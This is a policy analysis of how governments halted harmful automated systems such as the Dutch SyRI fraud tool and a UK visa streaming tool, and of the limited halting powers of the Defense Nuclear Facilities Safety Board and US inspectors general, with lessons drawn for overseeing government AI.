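SyRI (System Risk Indication) helped Dutch agencies decide whom to investigate for welfare and tax fraud. When two or more agencies asked for a SyRI project, the social affairs minister had their records combined. A processor replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model, which assigned points for suspicious signs, such as two agencies having different addresses for the same person. The processor decoded the cases that scored above a threshold, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate chose whom to report to the agencies. The agencies had to investigate further before imposing a penalty.

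The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, gave the first documented warning about SyRI in 2014. It wrote that the list of permitted data was so broad that it was hard to think of any personal data it left out. The government went ahead with the legislation. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), agencies launched five SyRI projects under the new law, all in what officials considered problem neighborhoods.

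A mayor stopped one of the five projects before any court ruled. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018) was a notice to residents that data on every household in two Rotterdam neighborhoods would go into SyRI from June 25, 2018. When the city council debated the project in July 2019, a majority was willing to continue. Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb ended it because he strongly doubted that it was legal, according to a letter from FNV (2021), a trade union federation that had joined the lawsuit against SyRI. Aboutaleb led one of the participating agencies, so he was an operator and not an overseer. His decision covered only Rotterdam.

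Civil society groups sued the Dutch state over SyRI, its fraud-detection system, on March 27, 2018 and won on February 5, 2020. The court accepted that fighting fraud with new technology was legitimate, but ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges found a risk of bias, though they did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. Because the risk model was secret, they concluded that neither they nor the people affected could check whether the safeguards removed that risk. They also objected that no independent body reviewed SyRI projects before they started.

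Parliament had trouble learning even whether SyRI worked. Buitenweg, an opposition member, asked about a project in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel. Van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, replied in writing that SyRI had produced 137 reports on individuals, which led to 41 addresses. She said nobody could reconstruct the whole procedure, because the ministry had deleted the data as the rules required (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)*). But the ministry had held a final report on the project for nine months. It published the report in June 2019, and Van Ark blamed the delay on staff changes. In a second exchange, she acknowledged that SyRI's results had played no part in the Capelle investigations, because some data fields had been filled in wrongly (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)*).

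The judgment had little left to halt. Van Ark wrote in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen*, 2020) that no SyRI projects were running and that no agency had asked for a new one in some time. The government did not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved its worth, and planned to develop a replacement. The case shows that a court can stop a government system, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the government badly wanted to keep the system.

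### The British visa tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications, partly by nationality. In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, challenged the tool. They asked the High Court to find it unlawful and to suspend it until a full review was complete (Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). They argued that it broke equality law and was irrational (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review*, 2020). The charity's barristers also objected that it encouraged confirmation bias, and said that officials relied on its output when deciding applications (Monckton Chambers, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, 2020).

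On August 3, before the hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool. It did so on August 7, about two months after the challenge began. The Home Office denied racial discrimination, HuffPost UK reported, but agreed to leave nationality out of the sorting until a new process was ready. It also promised to assess the new process's effects on equality and privacy, and to disclose those assessments.

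The Home Office agreed to abandon the tool two months after the lawsuit began, which is fast, but the harm started earlier. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* states that the tool had processed every visa application for years. Nobody has published a count of the applicants it treated unfairly. Because the Home Office settled by letter, no judge decided whether the tool was lawful. The Home Office kept the authority to restart it, and the charity would have had to sue again if it disliked the replacement.

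### How long the halts took

The table also includes ICE's 2026 retirement of Hurricane Score, though it is unknown whether anyone had raised an alarm about it.

| System | First documented alarm | Who could have stopped it | What came just before the halt | Time from alarm to halt | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, November 2014 | Human Services, ministers, courts | Solicitor-General's advice and litigation | 5 years, with a pause in early 2017 | 381,000 wrongly made to pay |
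| MiDAS | Unclear | The state agency, courts | Unclear | Unknown; ran for 22 months | At least 20,000 wrongly accused |
| SyRI | Council of State, 2014 | Social affairs minister, courts; a mayor for one local project | Court judgment | More than 5 years; 22 months from the lawsuit | Unknown; every household in two Rotterdam neighborhoods in one project |
| UK visa tool | Legal challenge, June 2020, or earlier | Home Office, courts | Legal challenge, before any hearing | About 2 months from the challenge | Every visa applicant for years, according to the claimants |
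| Hurricane Score | None known | Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Homeland Security | Unknown | Unknown; in use for about 7 years | Unknown |

Five systems are too few to support an average, and the sample is biased. Cases become well documented because of a lawsuit or an inquiry, so the sample leaves out systems that an agency quietly fixed within a week and harmful systems that nobody has noticed.

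### What carries over to AI

Most of these systems were simple programs. Robodebt and MiDAS went wrong largely through arithmetic that a clerk could have checked by hand. The Dutch state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, though the judges could not verify this. With modern AI, it could well take longer for anyone to raise the alarm. A lawyer could find Robodebt's central flaw by reading a description of the system, but most errors in a large trained model show up only in testing or use. American civilian agencies now have to test and monitor their high-impact AI, though, which may reveal some errors sooner.

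Operators of AI systems have a stake in continuing to use them, as operators of earlier automated systems did. Robodebt was a budget measure from which ministers expected savings. In the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she was struck by how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". In the Netherlands, the committee that advised the minister on SyRI projects consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud. One of them, the social affairs inspectorate, could take part in a project and also analyzed the data for it. An agency that depends on an AI system for its daily work, as the military increasingly does on Maven, has at least as strong a reason to keep using it.

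The other recurring problem is that no named person has a duty to stop the system. Several people in and around the Australian government, including lawyers and the head of a department, doubted that Robodebt was lawful. Some of them probably could have halted it, or at least asked a minister to, but each could treat the decision as somebody else's. Apparently no rule set a deadline for fixing the program or shutting it down after an adverse legal opinion. Rotterdam's mayor is the exception. He was personally responsible for the local project and ended it because of his doubts, without waiting for a judgment. This is only one case, as told by his allies in the dispute, but it fits the argument for naming someone in advance.

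### Whether courts are enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving halts to the courts. A judge does not report to the minister who wants the system running, and a judgment is binding, unlike an ombudsman's or auditor's report. Courts can also act before a final decision, and the British case suggests that the prospect of a hearing may be enough to stop a system. Some ministers may not act on anything less than a court ruling. An official named Ffrench, who briefed the Australian minister Stuart Robert on Robodebt in 2019, recalled Robert saying that legal advice was merely an opinion until a court declared the law. The royal commission's report, in a passage reprinted by North Coast Voices, adds that Ffrench was unsure at which meeting Robert had said this and had kept no record.

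But a court can stop a system only if someone entitled to sue brings a case. The judges in The Hague rejected the claims of two individuals in the SyRI lawsuit because they could not point to any sign that SyRI had processed their data. The case went ahead only because Dutch law lets some organizations sue on behalf of the public. American federal courts generally require a claimant to show a concrete injury, so a similar group in the United States might not get a hearing.

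Courts can sometimes stop a system before anyone shows that it has caused harm, although critics of relying on courts often say that judges can act only afterward. The Dutch court struck down the SyRI legislation because it lacked safeguards, without finding that the system had wrongly accused anyone. This kind of early ruling is possible where organizations can challenge the law itself. Otherwise, people have to contest their own cases one at a time. In Australia, the government continued Robodebt despite losing many such cases, and hundreds of thousands of people had paid before a court intervened.

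To stop a system, somebody also has to know that it exists. Dutch rules required the minister to announce the start of each SyRI project in the official gazette, which gave campaigners something to challenge. Even so, the court declined to order the state to disclose its risk models and pointed the claimants to a separate legal procedure. A classified military system would not be announced publicly. Unlike a court, an inspector general can review a police algorithm without waiting for somebody to bring a case.

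Courts are least suited to halting AI that is still in training. A model being trained at a national laboratory has not yet been used to refuse anyone a visa or issue a debt notice, so there may be nobody with a right to sue, however dangerous the finished model might be. Lawsuits can also be too slow: the SyRI case took 22 months from summons to judgment, and a training run can finish in much less time. Unless a judge ordered an interim halt, the model could be finished before the court ruled.

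## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: advice without the power to halt

Since 1988, the United States has had a standing body of experts, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), that can look for safety problems at the country's nuclear weapons plants without waiting for a lawsuit. The board keeps inspectors inside some of the plants, has a legal right to nearly all the safety information it asks for, and does not report to the plants' managers or the Energy Secretary. It is probably the closest American precedent for an expert overseer of a dangerous technology that the government runs itself, but it cannot order a plant to stop work.

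### Why Congress created the board

During the Cold War, the government put weapons production ahead of safety. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), it shielded the plants from outside oversight to maximize output, and workers, neighbors and the surrounding land suffered serious harm. Late in the Cold War, revelations of reckless operations and pressure from workers and residents pushed Congress to act.

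The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, adds in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) that the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had eroded public trust. Lawmakers doubted that the Energy Department could run its plants safely without an outside check. GAO suggests that by putting the board outside the department, Congress may in effect have acknowledged that internal reviewers would trade off safety against output.

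A company that runs a nuclear power station needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to shut down. The weapons plants have no such outside regulator for nuclear safety. The law describes the Energy Secretary as both their "operator and regulator". The Secretary is responsible for the plants and what they produce, and hires the contractors who run them. The Secretary's department also writes the nuclear safety rules, approves each plant's safety documents and grants exemptions from its own rules. In a July 2025 letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2025) called this the authority to "self-regulate".

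Congress left that arrangement in place in 1988 and added an adviser.

### What the board can demand

The President nominates members for the board's five seats, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may work for the department or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors. The board's staff cover roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites. GAO lists resident inspectors and other technical staff at five of those sites, including Los Alamos in New Mexico, where the department works with plutonium, and the Pantex Plant in Texas, where it assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons.

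The board has strong powers over information. DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2020) reproduces the law, which requires the Secretary of Energy to provide "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the board considers necessary for its work. The board can also set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary, so if it asks for a report on a faulty fire alarm by June 1, the Secretary must by law supply one. It can subpoena witnesses and documents and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Contractors must also cooperate, but only to the extent that their contracts provide or they consent.

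The board has little power over safety itself. It reviews the design of each new defense nuclear facility before construction starts, but by law nothing it does or fails to do in that review may delay or prevent construction. It cannot write rules, impose fines or close buildings. If a resident inspector at Los Alamos sees people handling plutonium next to a broken alarm, the inspector can tell the supervisor, who may well stop the work. The inspector can also describe the problem in a weekly report, which the board publishes, and the board can then demand a written explanation from the Secretary. But if the supervisor and the Secretary both think the work is safe enough, it continues.

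There are good reasons to prefer an adviser to a second regulator. The Secretary is responsible for both the nuclear deterrent and the safety of the plants, while a board that could close Pantex would not be responsible for weapons that went without maintenance. An adviser can also raise a concern early, without proving that anyone broke a rule. In one case from fiscal 2024, the designers of a plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any radiation dose. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on that assumption, and asked for a written report and a briefing.

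Because the board cannot order a halt, its influence depends on the Department of Energy's willingness to follow its advice. According to the board, the department cooperated fully for most of the past three decades.

The board has no jurisdiction over most government AI. It could ask about a model that helped run a plutonium plant, because the plant is a defense nuclear facility, but probably not about a model that a laboratory was training for general science, as in the Genesis Mission.

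### How long a recommendation takes

The board's most formal tool is a recommendation to the Secretary. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* section, 42 U.S.C. 2286d, lays down the procedure:

1. Draft: the board sends the Secretary a draft with its findings and data, at least 30 days before the final version.
2. Comment: the Secretary has 30 days to comment on the draft, and the board can allow more time.
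3. Publication: the board sends the final recommendation and promptly publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public then has 30 days to comment.
4. Acceptance or rejection: within 45 days of publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation in writing, in whole or in part. The board can grant up to 45 more days.
5. Reaffirmation: if the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must either reaffirm or revise it. The law sets no deadline for this.
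6. Final decision: the Secretary has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.
7. Implementation: the Secretary has 90 days after publishing the final decision to send the board a plan for whatever he or she accepted, or 135 days after explaining the delay to the board and Congress. The department then has a year to carry out the plan.

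A Secretary who accepts a recommendation without first rejecting it can therefore take 30 + 45 + 90 + 365 = 530 days to finish the work without missing a deadline or using an extension. The two fixed extensions bring that to 620 days. If the Secretary first rejects the recommendation and later accepts it, the process takes at least another 30 days or so, plus however long the board needs to reaffirm it. These figures exclude the time the board spends finding the problem and writing the draft.

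The law allows the department to start on a fix before it has sent a plan. A Secretary who misses the one-year deadline for finishing the work only has to tell Congress why it is late and when it will be done. The Secretary can also decide that an accepted recommendation is impracticable for budget reasons, or that it would affect the department's ability to meet the annual requirements for the weapons stockpile. In that case the Secretary reports the decision to the President and Congress, and the one-year deadline no longer applies.

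These deadlines suit buildings that stand for 50 years. An AI developer could train a model, deploy it and replace it within 530 days.

### When the danger is urgent

If the board decides that a recommendation concerns an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety, a shorter procedure replaces the first six steps. The board sends the recommendation to the Energy Secretary and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Defense Secretary. The Energy Secretary recommends a response to the President, who then accepts or rejects the board's recommendation.

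This removes the 30-day wait for comments on a draft and takes the warning to the President, who can order a halt within minutes. Once the President has the recommendation, the board must promptly publish it, unless it is classified, and send it to committees in Congress. The President must promptly tell those committees what he or she decided and why.

But the law sets no deadline for the Secretary or the President to decide, and it does not suspend the dangerous work in the meantime. The President also decides on the advice of the Secretary, who runs the plant. So even in an emergency, the board can only embarrass the people who have the authority to stop the work if they don't use it.

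### What its advice has achieved

The board rarely issues formal recommendations and gives most of its advice in letters. It issued its latest recommendation in January 2024. In fiscal 2024 it sent 20 letters with technical reports attached, and 10 of the letters included a binding demand for information. GAO's 2025 review does not give the total number of recommendations or the number the department has rejected.

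In its 1995 Recommendation 95-2, the board called for safety planning to be part of every job at the plants instead of a separate exercise. The department accepted the recommendation and built a department-wide system, Integrated Safety Management, around the idea. Contractors must define each job, analyze its hazards, put controls in place, work within them and learn from the results.

The department can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, so a rejection rate would be a poor measure of the board's influence. In Recommendation 2020-1, the board warned that the department's nuclear safety rules were too thin and ambiguous to guarantee adequate protection. The Secretary accepted the recommendation in 2021. The most important promised fix was a new nuclear safety order, which experts from industry, the department and the board drafted together. The department was due to issue it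 by December 27, 2024. In May 2025 it told the board that it could no longer estimate a date because of changes within the department. In July 2026, about five years after the Secretary accepted the recommendation, the board reported that the order and the other overdue commitments were still outstanding. The legal timetable for carrying out an accepted recommendation is less than two years.

The January 2024 recommendation has gone somewhat better. The board had found that Los Alamos was moving radioactive materials around its site without analyzing some possible accidents, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. The department agreed, among other things, to assess how far the problem extended. It delivered that assessment in September 2025, five months late, according to the board's October letter to the Secretary (DNFSB, 2025).

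By contrast, the department rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned plants at Savannah River that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board feared that a severe accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could expose people working nearby to significant doses of radiation. The board later used its power to demand information, and in October 2023 it ordered the department to report every year on safety upgrades at the plants. The order kept the issue under discussion for a while, and a department presentation in April 2026 still listed Recommendation 2019-2 among ongoing nuclear safety priorities. But the department missed the April 4 deadline for that year's report and gave no explanation.

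### The board's own failings

The board was independent of the department, but two outside reviews in 2018 found it dysfunctional. One came from the National Academy of Public Administration, which the board had hired to assess it, and the other from the inspector general who audits the board. Both attributed much of the trouble to a divisive relationship among the members. Members and staff had lost confidence in each other, and people outside the agency wondered whether it could do its job. In 2017 the board scored about 39 out of 100 for employee engagement and satisfaction.

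In a September 2025 follow-up, GAO found that the board had fully dealt with 36 of the 41 recommendations made by GAO and the other two reviewers. The engagement score had risen to 70 by 2024. But almost 60% of the board's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of that year. The board had also withdrawn its staffing plan in February 2025 to bring it into line with an executive order, and did not know when it would reissue the plan.

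One of the five unfinished items was to fill the empty seats. The board can't do that for itself.

### The first fight over access, 2018 to 2022

The board needs access to the department's information to give useful advice. In May 2018, during the first Trump administration, the department issued Order 140.1, which limited what its staff could share with the board. ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reported that the order kept sensitive information from the board, added legal hurdles for the board's staff and could stop the board from overseeing worker safety. Although the board's members disagreed on much else that year, both Democrats and Republicans told the department that the order appeared to break the law.

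Congress sided with the board. In December 2019 it amended the statute in four ways that matter here:

- "Prompt and unfettered access" replaced the older phrase "ready access".
- The department could no longer limit access according to how hazardous it rated a facility.
- The Secretary could refuse information only to a person who lacked a security clearance or did not need it for his or her duties, and had to give notice of the refusal in writing.
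- Both the board and the Secretary had to list the refusals for Congress twice a year, and the Secretary had to give reasons.

In October 2020 GAO found that the two agencies still had not worked together effectively to clarify their roles. According to the board, GAO also found that the 2018 order had wrongly treated access as the department's decision. The department revised its order, and a House committee told the agencies to write down how they would cooperate. They signed a memorandum of understanding on February 17, 2022, and a supplementary agreement that June. The trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor reported that the department refused no requests in 2021 or in the first half of 2022.

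### The March 2026 memorandum

The second fight began with delays. Patricia Lee (2026), by then the board's only member, told Congress in January 2026 that the Secretary had not formally refused anything in the previous six months, but that several answers were badly overdue. Because of one delay, the board had already lost its chance to advise on fire protection at an underground laboratory for subcritical experiments, which are tests on nuclear material that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The board tried for five months to get a meeting on the subject with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes and maintains nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, NNSA's leaders conditionally exempted the laboratory from some fire and life-safety requirements, although NNSA's own expert analysis had found no technical justification for an exemption.

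On March 10, 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office, sent a memorandum with new instructions to the department's field office managers. The board later published it in full. If department staff thought a request might exceed the board's authority, they were to provide nothing, say they needed to review the request, and refer it to headquarters and the department's lawyers. They were not to share drafts of safety standards or other "predecisional" material. They could also disregard any operational change that the board's staff requested on the spot.

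One reason McConnell and Sosson gave was that field offices had complained that the board's staff sometimes asked for more than the law allows. They also wrote that the board is an adviser, and that the Secretary, as the owner and operator of the plants, has to keep all authority to decide and act. They added that the department has wider duties, including physical security and protecting executive privilege, which allows a President and senior officials to keep some internal advice confidential. And the board's authority covers only defense nuclear facilities, while the department's sites also contain ordinary workshops, civilian laboratories and the weapons themselves.

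In an April 29 letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) answered the legal points. The board argued that the department can't substitute its own judgment, because the statute gives the board access to what "the Board considers necessary". It also objected to the treatment of drafts, since in 2019 Congress barred it from publishing deliberative material received from the department, and that rule would make no sense if the board had no right to receive any. McConnell and Sosson had cited a clause that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions, but they left out the next sentence, which gives the board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its other work.

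The text of the law clearly supports the board's access to drafts and weapons information. Officials do write more candidly when no outsider will read their drafts, which is the usual argument for keeping them private. Congress had that argument before it in 2019 and chose to protect candor by barring the board from publishing drafts while still letting it read them. Drafts also matter a great deal to an adviser that has no power to reverse a decision. An overseer of government AI would have the same need to see test results before a model was finished.

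The department has a better case on jurisdiction. Not every building at a weapons site is a defense nuclear facility, and the law lets the Secretary refuse information to people who do not need it for their duties. The department could argue that nobody on the board's staff needs a report about a civilian laboratory. But a single report often covers both kinds of building, and under the memorandum the operator decides which paragraphs the board may read. An AI overseer would probably have similar disputes over which models and uses it could oversee, unless the law specified who settles them.

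### What the department refused

In a report to Congress on July 10, DNFSB (2026) called its access problems the most significant in its history and listed eight explicit refusals in the first half of 2026.

| What the board wanted | What NNSA did, and the reason it gave |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular safety and operations call with all sites | Refused: only for NNSA staff and contractors. It supplied the slides |
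| Safety and startup reports from the Nevada field office | Stopped them, then sent copies with passages on other facilities blacked out |
| Schedule of work on safety documents in Nevada | Stopped it, then sent a copy with similar passages blacked out |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee | Refused: deliberative or predecisional |
| To observe planning meetings on upgrades to buildings and equipment | Refused: predecisional, and largely about other kinds of facility |
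| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | Refused: for internal purposes only |
| To observe council meetings that plan subcritical experiments | Refused after an internal review |
| Schedules of planned subcritical experiments | Refused: beyond the board's mission and focus |

Three of the eight refusals were partial, since the board got slides or edited reports. The refusal over Pantex looks the most serious. NNSA had permanently excused two projects there from the department's basic nuclear safety requirements, and the board could not read the technical justification. Neither "internal purposes" nor "predecisional" is one of the two grounds on which the Secretary may refuse information. The refusal of the experiment schedules might be allowed under the rule about what a person needs for his or her duties if the experiments were outside the board's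 remit, but the board insists that they are within it.

The board also counted long silences as refusals. It listed nine overdue requests from its staff, along with eight overdue reports, briefings and commitments, including an annual report on preventing accidental chain reactions and a response to the board's investigation at Pantex. In one case, the delay had the same effect as a refusal. The board had asked the department to list, by December 18, 2025, the safety regulations it was considering letting expire. The department neither sent the list nor refused to. In May 2026 it issued a rule that put expiry dates on several of its regulations, which made the request moot.

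At least one safety review has stopped. The board's staff were examining the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because stray current from a faulty tester could be extremely dangerous. NNSA took part in two meetings in January and February. On March 11, one day after the date on the memorandum, NNSA paused its cooperation to consider whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject. It had given no answer by July.

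Staff kept trying to settle matters locally. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) records that they met the Nevada field office's lawyer on April 16 to discuss the office's recent practice of refusing them information under the memorandum.

The department has stressed how much it still provides. The day after the board's April letter, Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, said that the department formally tracks the board's requests and typically gives it more than 3,000 documents a year. That total does not answer the board's objection to losing particular documents and meetings about the most hazardous work. The Secretary, Chris Wright, had not replied to the April letter by the time of the July report, although the board had set a binding deadline of May 30.

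Publicity has not yet ended the dispute. SRS Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), a post by a group that campaigns on the Savannah River Site, quotes a Seattle Times article from August in which Senator Patty Murray of Washington called for unobstructed oversight. The article also reported that the department had relaxed some of its own safety standards in 2026, including limits on radiation exposure, while weapons production was speeding up. SRS Watch later reported a fire with a radioactive release at the Savannah River National Laboratory on October 28, and said that the board had warned about problems with fire suppression there. The warning alone does not establish whether those problems made the fire worse.

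On November 12, the Arms Control Association said the department was still refusing requests. It also criticized Project Velocity, a department program it believes is meant to weaken safety rules. On November 23, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. The board had told Congress in the summer that it could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases there.

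In theory, the board could subpoena the documents. But only the chair, or a member the chair designates, can sign a subpoena, and Patricia Lee signs her letters as "Board Member". A court might also be reluctant to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch. The more practical remedy is Congress, which forced the department to back down in 2019.

### The loss of the quorum

The board needs three members for a quorum and has not had all five since 2017. It had fewer than three for the first time from October 2023 to July 2024, and fell below three again in January 2025, when its chair's term ended. That left Thomas Summers, who became acting chair, and Patricia Lee. Summers's term ended on October 18, 2025, and Lee has been the only member since. The seats emptied without the President removing anyone, because terms ended and nobody replaced the members who left, so a law against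 removing members would not have helped.

A reform meant to improve the board made this worse. Members could once stay on after their terms expired. After the infighting of 2018, Congress barred them from doing so unless their departure would make the board lose its quorum. Board officials told GAO that the aim was to ensure turnover among members who did not work well with others. But a quorum is three members, and by October 2025 the board had only two, so the exception did not apply to Summers and the board shrank to one.

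The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section lets the chair use most of the board's powers for up to one year without a quorum, in consultation with another member. The chair must notify Congress within 30 days that the quorum is gone. After another 30 days, the chair can make recommendations and open investigations, but only if another member agrees, and must report each one to Congress.

The board lost its quorum on January 31, 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, so the one-year fallback expired at the end of January 2026. In practice, it had probably failed more than three months earlier, because Summers's departure left no second member to consult or to agree to anything. The board has therefore been unable to issue a formal recommendation since October 2025, even about an imminent or severe threat.

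The board's staff still inspect plants and publish reports, and Shetty (2025) noted in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that their work on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos was continuing. Before leaving, Summers gave senior officials the power to issue reporting requirements, the board's one binding tool (DNFSB, 2025).

It is unclear whether that delegation holds. Some career officials in the department have said it did not answer certain requests because the board has no quorum. The board replies that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and that it delegated its functions lawfully. The statute supports the first point, since the access clause doesn't mention a quorum. The second is harder to judge because the clause that lets the chair delegate mainly covers managing the agency's staff, organization and money. GAO concluded from its reading that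 after a year without a quorum the board could offer essentially only non-binding advice. If GAO is right, a Secretary could ignore the board's reporting requirements as easily as its letters.

The board's ability to hold hearings is similarly uncertain. The law allows fewer than three members to hold one, but the board's officials told GAO that the board could not hold any once the year was over. This is probably because a single member needs the board's authorization, which requires a vote.

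The law puts some pressure on the President to fill the seats. Within 180 days of the end of a member's term, he must either nominate someone or explain to the Senate Armed Services Committee why he has not, with a plan for nominating someone in the next 90 days. If he misses that deadline too, he must send a further explanation at least every 90 days, but he can leave the seat empty indefinitely as long as he keeps sending them.

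The White House had not named a nominee by the time Summers left, though he told Exchange Monitor that he understood the administration was vetting two people (*Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*, 2025). More than a year later, in November 2026, the Arms Control Association complained that the White House still had not nominated enough members.

The board needs two new members to reach three, and even prompt nominations would take time to help. Summers and Lee each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A member's five-year term starts when the previous term for that seat ends, even if the seat is empty, so a slow confirmation also shortens the new member's service. Lee lost nearly two years of her term this way. Her term ends in October 2027, and the law does not allow her a second one. If the Senate has confirmed nobody else by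 then, the board will have no members.

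## Inspectors general: investigation without the power to halt

Unlike the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, inspectors general can already examine most of the AI that federal agencies use. Every large department has an inspector general, and each office has a single head, so it can't lose a quorum. An inspector general can read an agency's internal files, question its staff and publish what went wrong, but cannot order the agency to stop using a dangerous system.

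### What the 1978 Act provides

After the Watergate scandal, Congress wanted independent auditors inside the departments, according to The Washington Times (2025). It created them with the Inspector General Act of 1978. In the large departments, the President nominates and the Senate confirms the inspector general. The department head has general supervision over the inspector general but normally may not prevent an audit or investigation.

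The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title gives inspectors general a right to "timely access" to all records, reviews, recommendations and other materials their agency holds about its programs. For an AI system, that would include test results, error logs and any memo in which an employee argued against deploying it.

An inspector general can subpoena documents and data from companies and individuals, but not from federal agencies. A federal court can enforce the subpoena. In an investigation of a benefits tool, the inspector general could compel the vendor to hand over its logs, but would depend on the agency to obey the rule giving inspectors general access to its records. If the agency unreasonably refuses, the inspector general reports this to the agency head, who may have ordered the refusal. Under a 2022 amendment to the U.S. Code, the inspector general must notify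 Congress if the agency still hasn't provided the information 30 days later.

Many investigations start with a tip to a hotline. An inspector general who receives a complaint from an employee may not reveal that person's identity without consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. The law also forbids managers from punishing the employee for complaining.

The U.S. Code requires inspectors general to send their recommendations to Congress as well as to the agency head, and to post them online within three days. They must also report twice a year on their work as a whole and describe any attempt by the agency to interfere, including through budget cuts or delays in providing information.

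An inspector general who learns of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must immediately report it to the agency head in a "seven-day letter". The agency head then has seven days to send the report to Congress and may add comments. This is far quicker than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's ordinary procedure, but the agency can keep the system running during those seven days and afterward.

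### How a report can lead to a halt

The 1978 Act does not let an agency transfer responsibility for running its programs to its inspector general, so the inspector general's oversight is advisory. This restriction makes sense because an inspector general who decided which systems could operate would later have to audit those decisions.

Agencies must decide within six months how to respond to each recommendation in an audit report, and must finish any agreed action within 12 months of the report. They can meet the requirement by deciding to do nothing. If an agency promises a fix and misses the deadline, the inspector general must keep listing the matter in the twice-yearly reports, but the law sets no penalty.

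An inspector general's report can still lead to a halt if it persuades someone with the authority to stop the system. The agency head may not have known about the problem, or may find it hard to defend once the report is public. Congress can cut off the system's funding. An inspector general who finds evidence of a federal crime must promptly tell the Attorney General. People harmed by the system can also use the findings in a lawsuit. Such findings would have helped the many Australians who fought their Robodebt demands without knowing about the government's own legal advice.

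Inspectors general have another way to press for a halt to civilian AI under M-25-21, which obliges agencies to discontinue high-impact uses that lack the required safeguards. An inspector general could show that a tool affects people's safety and that nobody tested it before deployment. The agency would still decide whether the duty applied, but it would have to reject a published finding to keep the tool running unchanged.

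### The fight over Justice Department records

The original Act entitled inspectors general to access "all records", but it took a long dispute to establish what that meant. From 2010 the FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, or reviewed them at length before handing them over. Its lawyers argued that separate laws restricted who could see grand jury testimony, wiretap recordings and credit reports, with no exception for inspectors general.

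In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, largely agreed with the FBI. Inspector General Michael Horowitz objected that his office would need permission from the department it was supposed to investigate.

The Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016 reversed that result. Inspectors general now have access to their agencies' records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless an act of Congress expressly mentions them and limits their access. Grand jury records remain a partial exception. Most inspectors general need the Attorney General's approval to see them, though the Justice Department's own inspector general does not. The Attorney General has 15 days to decide on a request.

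The 2016 law should help inspectors general investigate AI systems. An agency might claim that a trade secrets law or a confidentiality clause in a contract prevents it from sharing a vendor's test results. Neither would normally meet the new standard for withholding information. But the FBI delayed investigations for about six years by relying on a doubtful reading of the old standard.

### When an agency head can block an inquiry

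Some laws expressly limit inspectors general, and these limits matter most for military and intelligence AI. Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Secretary can prohibit the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation, issuing a subpoena or seeing certain information if the Secretary determines that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The power covers inquiries that need information on sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, some criminal investigations or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

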